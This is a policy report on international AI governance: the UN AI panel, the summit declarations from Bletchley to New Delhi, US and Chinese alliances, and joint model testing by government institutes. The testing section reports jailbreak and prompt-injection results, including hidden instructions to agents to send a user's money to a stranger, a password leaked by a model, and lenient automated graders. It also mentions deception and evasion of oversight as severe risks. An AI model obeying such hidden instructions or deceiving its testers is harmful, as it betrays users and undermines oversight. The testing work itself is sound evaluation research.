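The earlier consensus broke down when the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and states approved the list by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the panel and its companion dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and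 competence".

The panel had not yet written anything, so this objection was to the institution, not its findings. The argument about the UN's mandate would not explain why the Safety Report had appeared without American support nine days earlier, because the UN does not run that report.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on rules for writing reports and managing differences of opinion, and to publish them. China wanted the panel to prioritize capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves.

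The panel's main finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled every four to seven months.

If the length of task an agent can do doubles every seven months, an agent that can now do a one-hour task will manage one of about 11 hours in two years. If the length doubles every four months, it will manage one of 64 hours. A government planning two years ahead therefore faces a sixfold uncertainty even if it is sure that the trend will continue. The panel's charts show a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024.

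Test scores rose quickly too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once models score almost perfectly on a test, their scores no longer show which model is more capable.

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Governments can use these figures to judge roughly who could build a frontier model, but the figures would not include a cluster that a state had hidden. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, and the panel notes that government experts mostly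 receive the test data that developers choose to share.

The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its report leaves out some of the uses that rival states fear most, including autonomous weapons and any military use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say policymakers face an evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel puts more weight on the risk of delay, writing that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

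Cyberattacks show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. The Safety Report of February 2026 found that AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks entirely on their own. That spring, according to the UN panel, new models from leading developers autonomously found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A government that had based its cyber defences on the February findings would have needed to revise them after about two months.

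Evidence on other questions, such as AI's effect on jobs, arrives slowly. Bengio told reporters that studies of this effect take a year or two, and the models keep improving in the meantime. The panel found that young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fared worse, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It could not say which result would be typical.

Bengio advised decision makers to choose policies that would work whether progress stalled or sped up. Guterres went further at the launch and told governments not to wait. That was his own political judgement. The dilemma the scientists describe gives reasons for caution about both acting early and waiting.

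The dilemma also limits how much a shared report can build trust. Two governments may accept every finding, yet one restrains its developers at once while the other waits for better evidence. The first may see the delay as an attempt to pull ahead, even though the second is responding honestly to the same facts.

### Speed and government approval

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. Its member governments help define the questions, review drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while experts remain responsible for the underlying assessment. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that each assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised.

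| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing people | Nominate advisers, but not writers | Appoint all 40 members from the secretary-general's list | Appoint leadership bodies |
| Governments' role in the text | Comment through their nominees | None; the panel claims full discretion | Review drafts and approve the summary |
| Pace | About a year between editions | About six weeks for the preliminary report, then yearly | Six to seven years |

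AI changes too fast for the climate panel's timetable. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year report cycle, and the findings would be out of date. Ressa said that the UN panel's data ran only to May 2026 and that this already felt like a while ago.

The faster process gives governments no stake in the result. A government that has argued over a summary and approved each line will find it awkward to dispute the findings later. No government approved any line of the UN panel's report, so each can praise it or ignore it without contradicting itself. But line-by-line approval also gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken the text. Bengio mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's summary as a reason for keeping science and policy apart.

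States argued over this balance when they negotiated the resolution. According to Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI and so knew their side best, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel for administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. Oweke writes that states settled for a vague text that did not say how the panel should make its rules, and left the panel's leaders to work them out.

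The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the report and could add footnotes. The footnotes could record an objection without changing the scientists' text. Other states would also learn from them which findings a rival disputes.

### The case against recommendations

At the United Nations press conference that launched the report, journalists kept asking why the panel had made no recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth. He said that policy proposals would politicise the panel's work and make governments trust its evidence less, and that policy belonged in the UN Global Dialogue, where states meet to discuss AI. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington,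 Beijing and Manila.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had also begun by describing the problem, and that this approach had not worked. Bengio replied that scientists can argue for policies in other roles, as both co-chairs do. This keeps the report out of the policy debate, but a government that dislikes Bengio's public views on AI risk may not separate them from the report.

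The panel did not strictly follow its own rule. In one area of policy, it said the most urgent shift required was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. It also described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuing talks among developers, states and scientists. A UN body was thus suggesting a larger role for the UN, which the United States had objected to in February. Still, the panel endorsed no treaty or limit on development, and most of its report would be as useful to a government that opposed regulation as to one that favoured it.

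### The dispute over independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not demonstrated the independence it claimed. They objected that outsiders had no way to check, but did not allege that anyone had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the project.

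The simplest part of the complaint concerns the panel's funding and its members' jobs. The panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not disclose the amounts or any conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The critics are right that readers cannot judge such ties from a list of donors. The European Medicines Agency would be a better model here than the climate panel, because it puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while the climate panel reviews them in confidence.

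Independence from the UN is also in question. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. Tucker and colleagues write that the office houses the secretariat anyway.

The critics also say the panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreement. This is partly right. The panel did report conflicting studies, such as those on young workers, and listed areas where it could draw no confident conclusion. But it did not show where its own members disagreed, saying only that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa made a stronger claim, describing the contents as "the minimum we all agree on".

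If Ressa's description is accurate, the method predictably understates the panel's concern. Ressa said that a group of 40 drifts towards the centre, and called the result the floor of the panel's concern. A government that wants to know how bad things could get would learn more from the minority views that this process removes.

Critics also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. The objection applies to the panel's account of AI's hacking abilities, which draws on Anthropic's publications about its own model. It applies less to the doubling of task length, which comes from METR, a research organisation that does not build frontier models. The critics' claim that the panel neglected everyday harms in favour of catastrophic ones is weaker, since much of the report deals with jobs, schools, neglected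 languages and children's safety.

Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including how it treats minority positions. Britain had made a similar request in February. Publishing the method would take the panel little effort and would give governments a reason to trust its findings besides its members' reputations.

Agreement between the two reports cannot fill that gap, because they are not fully independent. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several claims, including the evidence dilemma. The panel's agreement with the Safety Report therefore adds less evidence than it seems to.

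### Effects on policy

The best evidence that either report changed policy comes from a meeting of policy experts in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Participants said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and have led to work on tracking those risks. According to the summary, California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires public reporting on frontier AI, also draws on the Safety Report, as well as on a study by the state.

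This evidence is second-hand, and it does not show that either government would have acted differently without the report. Any influence on California's law must have come from the first edition, because the state passed the law before the second appeared. Still, if officials in China and California now sort AI risks under similar headings, they can compare incidents and rules more easily. They may disagree about how likely each risk is, and participants in the same meeting were divided over whether Chinese policymakers yet take catastrophic risk seriously.

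The participants credited the UN panel with less. They thought its report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, but the summary mentions no law or decision that resulted from it, and three weeks would have been very little time for one. The most forceful government intervention of that summer came in June, before the panel had published anything, when an American order made Anthropic disable its two most advanced models for 18 days. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

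## Summit declarations and the UN dialogue

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. They requested the International AI Safety Report at the first, and many of them agreed on a joint text at each one. These texts are not binding, and no outsider checks whether governments act on them. They require even less of a state than the Cold War hotline, which each side had to keep running. Still, rival governments accepted the wording, and its changes from summit to summit show what they were willing to say together in public about the dangers of AI.

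### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the first summit declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. One reason they gave for their concern was that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made their capabilities hard to predict.

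The governments promised little action. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support a research network. Each would write its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

A smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

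The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed on the next declaration in Seoul in May 2024. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) places innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "inter-related goals" and supports the creation of AI safety institutes. Its annex, a statement of intent on safety science (also published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), led to the international network of institutes.

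A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The group resembled Bletchley's, but without China, Brazil and Ireland, and with Mexico and New Zealand added. The statement describes two abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

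The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. They wrote only of an "ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France, but Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported this as a commitment to shared limits.

An agreed threshold would have helped states judge one another, because they could have asked whether a model had crossed it and what its developer then did. No other summit text came as close to a testable promise. But without China, the threshold would have covered only one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

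### Paris and New Delhi

China again signed the summit statement in Paris in February 2025, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains no thresholds and none of the words "catastrophic", "severe" or "frontier". The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They used the word "risks" only once, about the quality of public information. Most of the text concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development.

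The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, as ThePrint reported, but their complaints differed. The American vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the statement lacked enough practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Softer wording on safety might have satisfied the United States, but it would not have resolved Britain's objections.

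A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China and Russia. Counts of the endorsers differ. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations when the text came out. The list attached to the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 in all, probably because a few endorsed it late.

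The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks and of ways to address them. In a closely similar sentence in the 2026 New Delhi declaration, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

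A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already lacked the safety language and is almost identical to the final text, so no delegation removed that language in a last-minute bargain. The draft was itself a revision, so an earlier version may have been stronger.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office and led the American delegation, made clear that signing did not mean a change of policy. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The Brookings Institution commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the voluntary wording made the American signature possible, and that Washington may be open to loose cooperation while opposing binding rules. That is plausible, but the United States also gave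 up nothing by signing.

| Summit | Who agreed | Strongest wording on danger | What it set up or started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | The International AI Safety Report; a smaller group's work on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks from help with weapons and from models that evade oversight | The plan for a network of safety institutes; work on thresholds |
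| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "risks of AI to information integrity" | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | At least 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | "potential security aspects" | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and tools; several other voluntary platforms |

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the language on danger weakened. A larger group may find it harder to agree on strong words, and Seoul fits that explanation, since the ministers there wrote the most specific text without China. But the United States also had a new government from January 2025, and France and India had different priorities as hosts from Britain and South Korea. According to Brookings, much of the world also fears being shut out of AI by costs, regulation or systems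 that do not suit its needs. Governments with that fear had more to gain from a summit about access than from another about frontier models.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The host of each summit decided who could attend. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations, 2026). The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia.

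Six months of consultation beforehand brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The difference does not show that governments think AI is safe. Most of them build no frontier models and have no say in how Americans or Chinese build them, but they can train officials and buy computing power, and a ministry that doesn't will face questions at home. The ranking is also weak evidence of what is thought by the few governments whose conduct matters most for frontier safety, because their views are a small share of the total.

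Building agreement on safety through the UN is harder when some countries came to Geneva for chips and training. Such a country may support a safety rule as part of a bargain that gives it both, but oppose the same rule if it looks like a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

Guterres tried to cover both concerns. According to IISD (2026), a sustainable-development think tank, he set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Kratsios had already complained in New Delhi that the dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

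Tanner and colleagues summarised a July discussion in which policy experts were cautiously positive about the UN dialogue. More than one thought it had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found the dialogue abstract and could not see what would follow, partly because the UN was about to change its leadership.

The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel, whose members serve three-year terms, could therefore outlast the forum where governments discuss its findings. With one meeting left, governments can exchange views, but they have little time to agree on a measure and then review whether states have carried it out.

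### Rival groupings

While the UN was bringing all countries together, the United States and China were each recruiting partners. On 25 June 2026, at a meeting in Washington, the United States and 34 others signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It came out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. The statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a future of AI built on "trusted collaboration, economic security, innovation, and fair competition".

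According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), they also agreed to regulate AI in ways that favour innovation and to explore exporting AI systems together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a choice of pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and note that it excludes Canada and Mexico. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports these complaints but defends the initiative as the best-placed grouping of its kind. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories had a more immediate worry after the June order against Anthropic and wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American AI.

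China's project is more formal. On 16 July, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), WAICO operates outside the UN system. But China's government says it supports AI governance under the UN, and Guterres attended the ceremony.

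Reports disagree about how many countries signed on the first day. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 29, while Asia Times (2026) wrote of 28 partner nations, apparently leaving out China. The ministry then announced eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, which brought the total to 37 (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the total was 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so one more country had probably signed. China was then the only member whose legislature had approved the agreement, and the organisation was not yet fully operating.

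Alongside WAICO, China has mostly offered practical help. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. But the foreign ministry also wants members to coordinate their "governance rules and technical standards", which could make the organisation more than an aid programme.

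Some experts in the July discussion dismissed the launch as mostly for show, saying it had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, counts ten African countries among the first 29, which is hard to reconcile with the criticism about Africa. The criticism about commitments is more convincing.

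Several of the experts feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would split the discussion of AI governance into two camps. So far the division is incomplete. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed China's agreement three weeks later, which suggests that some governments intend to benefit from both.

In September, ministers from both camps endorsed the same American-led principles at a meeting of the G20, a group of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls for policies that promote innovation and the "secure, reliable, trustworthy, and widespread deployment and adoption" of new technology.

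The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles urge governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider the cost of delay when vetting new products. Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters that Kratsios told the delegates governments should write rules only for truly new situations. G20 leaders were due to consider the principles in December at Donald Trump's golf club in Florida.

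Chen (2026) called China's signature "a rare show of tech alignment with the U.S." in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Yet at about the same time, China's internet regulator publicly warned of extreme risks from a loss of control over AI. The EU also backed the principles, a month after the transparency rules in its own AI-specific law took effect. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the principles recommend using existing rules for each sector "where appropriate". Each government can decide when that is, which helps explain how China and the EU could both sign.

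The Carolina Principles depart further from Bletchley than any other text of 2026. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes them as favouring rules against demonstrated harms over rules against hypothetical risks. In effect, they respond to the evidence dilemma by waiting for more evidence. At Bletchley, most of the same governments had treated uncertainty about AI's capabilities as a reason to act quickly.

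### What governments mean by "safe" and "trustworthy"

Trump and Xi both stated their positions on AI on 19 November, when leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His administration has called AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, since September, without tying the term to any measured level of ability. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

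Both governments could therefore say they wanted AI to be safe, and both had signed texts calling for AI that is "secure" and "trustworthy", but they use these words differently.

In New Delhi, Kratsios used "trust" partly to mean the American public's confidence in AI products, which the government would earn by protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting intellectual property and safeguarding workers. He also promised foreign buyers secure supply chains with little risk of hidden "backdoors". The AI Opportunity Partnership uses "trusted" in much the same sense, in which whether a system deserves trust depends largely on who made it.

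Xi said in Shanghai that AI must be "secure and controllable", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose between them. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people can stop a system that misbehaves, or that the state can decide what the system tells citizens.

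The Seoul ministers had a narrower concern, the behaviour of the model itself. Suppose an American company releases a model that sometimes deceives its testers, and runs it on American chips in an allied country. An official who cares about supply chains could call the model trusted, although the ministers had listed deception as a possible severe risk. The same official might refuse to buy a Chinese model that never deceived anyone.

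Vague words are useful in diplomacy because each government can sign without giving up its own meaning or conceding the argument. But endorsing "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is a promise so easy to make that it gives rivals almost no information. The refusals to sign in Paris were more informative because they showed that the American government would accept at least minor diplomatic damage to avoid a text it disliked, and that the British government wanted more attention to security.

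### Are the declarations empty?

Daily Sabah noted that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found "gaping silences" in it and asked whether such texts would end up as ceremonial footnotes. Kratsios told the summit that countries should not join international efforts that are "purely symbolic", though his government endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration.

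Seoul offers better evidence for the charge, because the ministers there aimed to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no explanation of what happened to the proposals. The signatories had no procedure for requesting an explanation, as the text they had signed was voluntary.

Defenders answer that the meetings produced institutions that outlasted them. Bletchley led to the Safety Report, and the American government set up its AI Safety Institute after that summit. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes the international network that leaders planned in Seoul. Around the time of the Paris summit, the OECD introduced a framework for developers to report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

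The defence is convincing for the first two summits. Governments now have shared evidence and technical counterparts that they lacked in 2023, though Britain and the United States could have founded testing bodies without any declaration. The defence is weaker for Paris and New Delhi, where most of the new bodies deal with access, energy, jobs or science. The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to dealing with safety, but the governments in New Delhi only "recognize the development" of it.

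The plans for joint testing also came from the group of ten countries and the EU, which never included China. China takes part mainly in one of the frontier safety institutions the summits produced, the Safety Report. The declarations both rivals signed have created little else that would help either judge the other's AI.

Regular contact is harder to assess because its benefits may appear outside the meetings themselves. At a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, and afterwards called the conversation "great". The two governments were then preparing their first official talks devoted to AI since Trump's return to office. The G20 meeting gave the two men an occasion to speak, although they could have found another.

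The experts who met in July doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. They suggested working on how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download, and how to report the risks AI poses to the financial system.

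## Joint testing by government AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had planned in Seoul, began work in November 2024. Government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched it in San Francisco, according to its mission statement (2024). Its members have since tested several AI models together. They often disagreed at first about the same model, sometimes by a lot, although they were allies with no reason to mislead one another.

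### The network and its members

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted that the new name omitted "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

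Two of the leading members had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to write guidelines for secure AI and help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the network, including promoting innovation and practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

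The network had studied testing methods from the start, so the new name changed its stated purpose more than its daily work. The name probably also made membership easier for an American government that disliked talk of safety.

CAISI's place within that government is less settled. Tanner and colleagues report that it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. But in June 2026 an executive order set up a separate voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. Foreign institutes may therefore have built a working relationship with an office that does not run the most important American tests.

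China has never belonged to the network. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls China's exclusion unfortunate.

### Three laboratories and one model

Testing the same model does not show whether two institutes would agree if they run different tests. Just before the network's launch, the American and British institutes shared results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they had run "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). To compare how institutes test, the network needed several of them to run the same test.

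American, British and Singaporean teams ran a pilot joint test in October and November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, mostly using public tests that were already too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. They wanted to learn about the testing process more than about the model.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and found that the scores differed because their software extracted the final answer in different ways and cut off the reasoning at different lengths. The software marks a problem wrong if it misses a correct answer or stops the model before it gives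 one. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining the prompt, and it scored 82.7.

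Nobody had made an error this time. The American result was closer to the best the model could do, while the British result was closer to what a casual user might see. In a dispute between rivals, a government that wanted its own model to look less capable could use the basic prompt and still describe its method truthfully.

### Languages and automated graders

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes had translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A third AI model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes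 graded them in the languages they knew.

Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but some gaps were large. Japan's team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An institute that tested only in English would have greatly overestimated how well the model resists these attempts in Japanese.

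The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It tended to be too lenient. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, it passed 59 of the 111 that people judged unacceptable and rejected none that people accepted. A common reason for the leniency was that the answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway.

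Some of the grader's mistakes were obvious. In a French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The grader decided that the model had kept the secret.

Institutes may also disagree on what counts as harmful. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team could not use it because that copyright has expired in Canada. French and English graders reached different verdicts on answers with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail makes an answer usable.

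A model can also pass a safety test by giving irrelevant answers. Many of the Telugu answers were harmless only for that reason. If two institutes score such answers differently, one may record the model as safe and the other as incompetent.

The exercise also covered cybersecurity. Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 public hacking tasks and an unpublished French test, and Japan and South Korea translated the material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members agreed on the prompts beforehand this time, which saved much of the work of reconciling results later.

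### Agents, settings and tools

By July 2025 the network had moved on to agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and use software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants in the third exercise. The United States is not among them, although the testers used US CAISI's version of one set of tasks.

Singapore led the part of the joint test on fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Across nine languages, the larger of two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller in about 23%. The better of two automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language.

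The agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which studied the Farsi results, doubted that caution explained this. The agents often failed to operate the translated tools, so they may have been unable to carry out the attack. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part on two other downloadable models. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each task, the same tools, and the same limit on how much text the model could process. They also fixed the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Then they changed one setting at a time.

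When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39%, while the other model hardly changed. The second model had other settings that kept it from choosing unlikely words, which may explain the difference. Two laboratories that each used their own usual temperature could therefore disagree about the first model even if they agreed about the second.

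Taking away a tool affected the scores less than the testers expected, because the agents found other ways to run their commands. But they used much more text to do so. Without its tool for running Python programs, one model used 120 times as much text on the easier tasks. A laboratory with a tighter limit on text might have recorded many of those attempts as failures.

Some failures came from the test itself. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults like missing files or broken connections in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The testers thought more capable models would often have worked around these faults.

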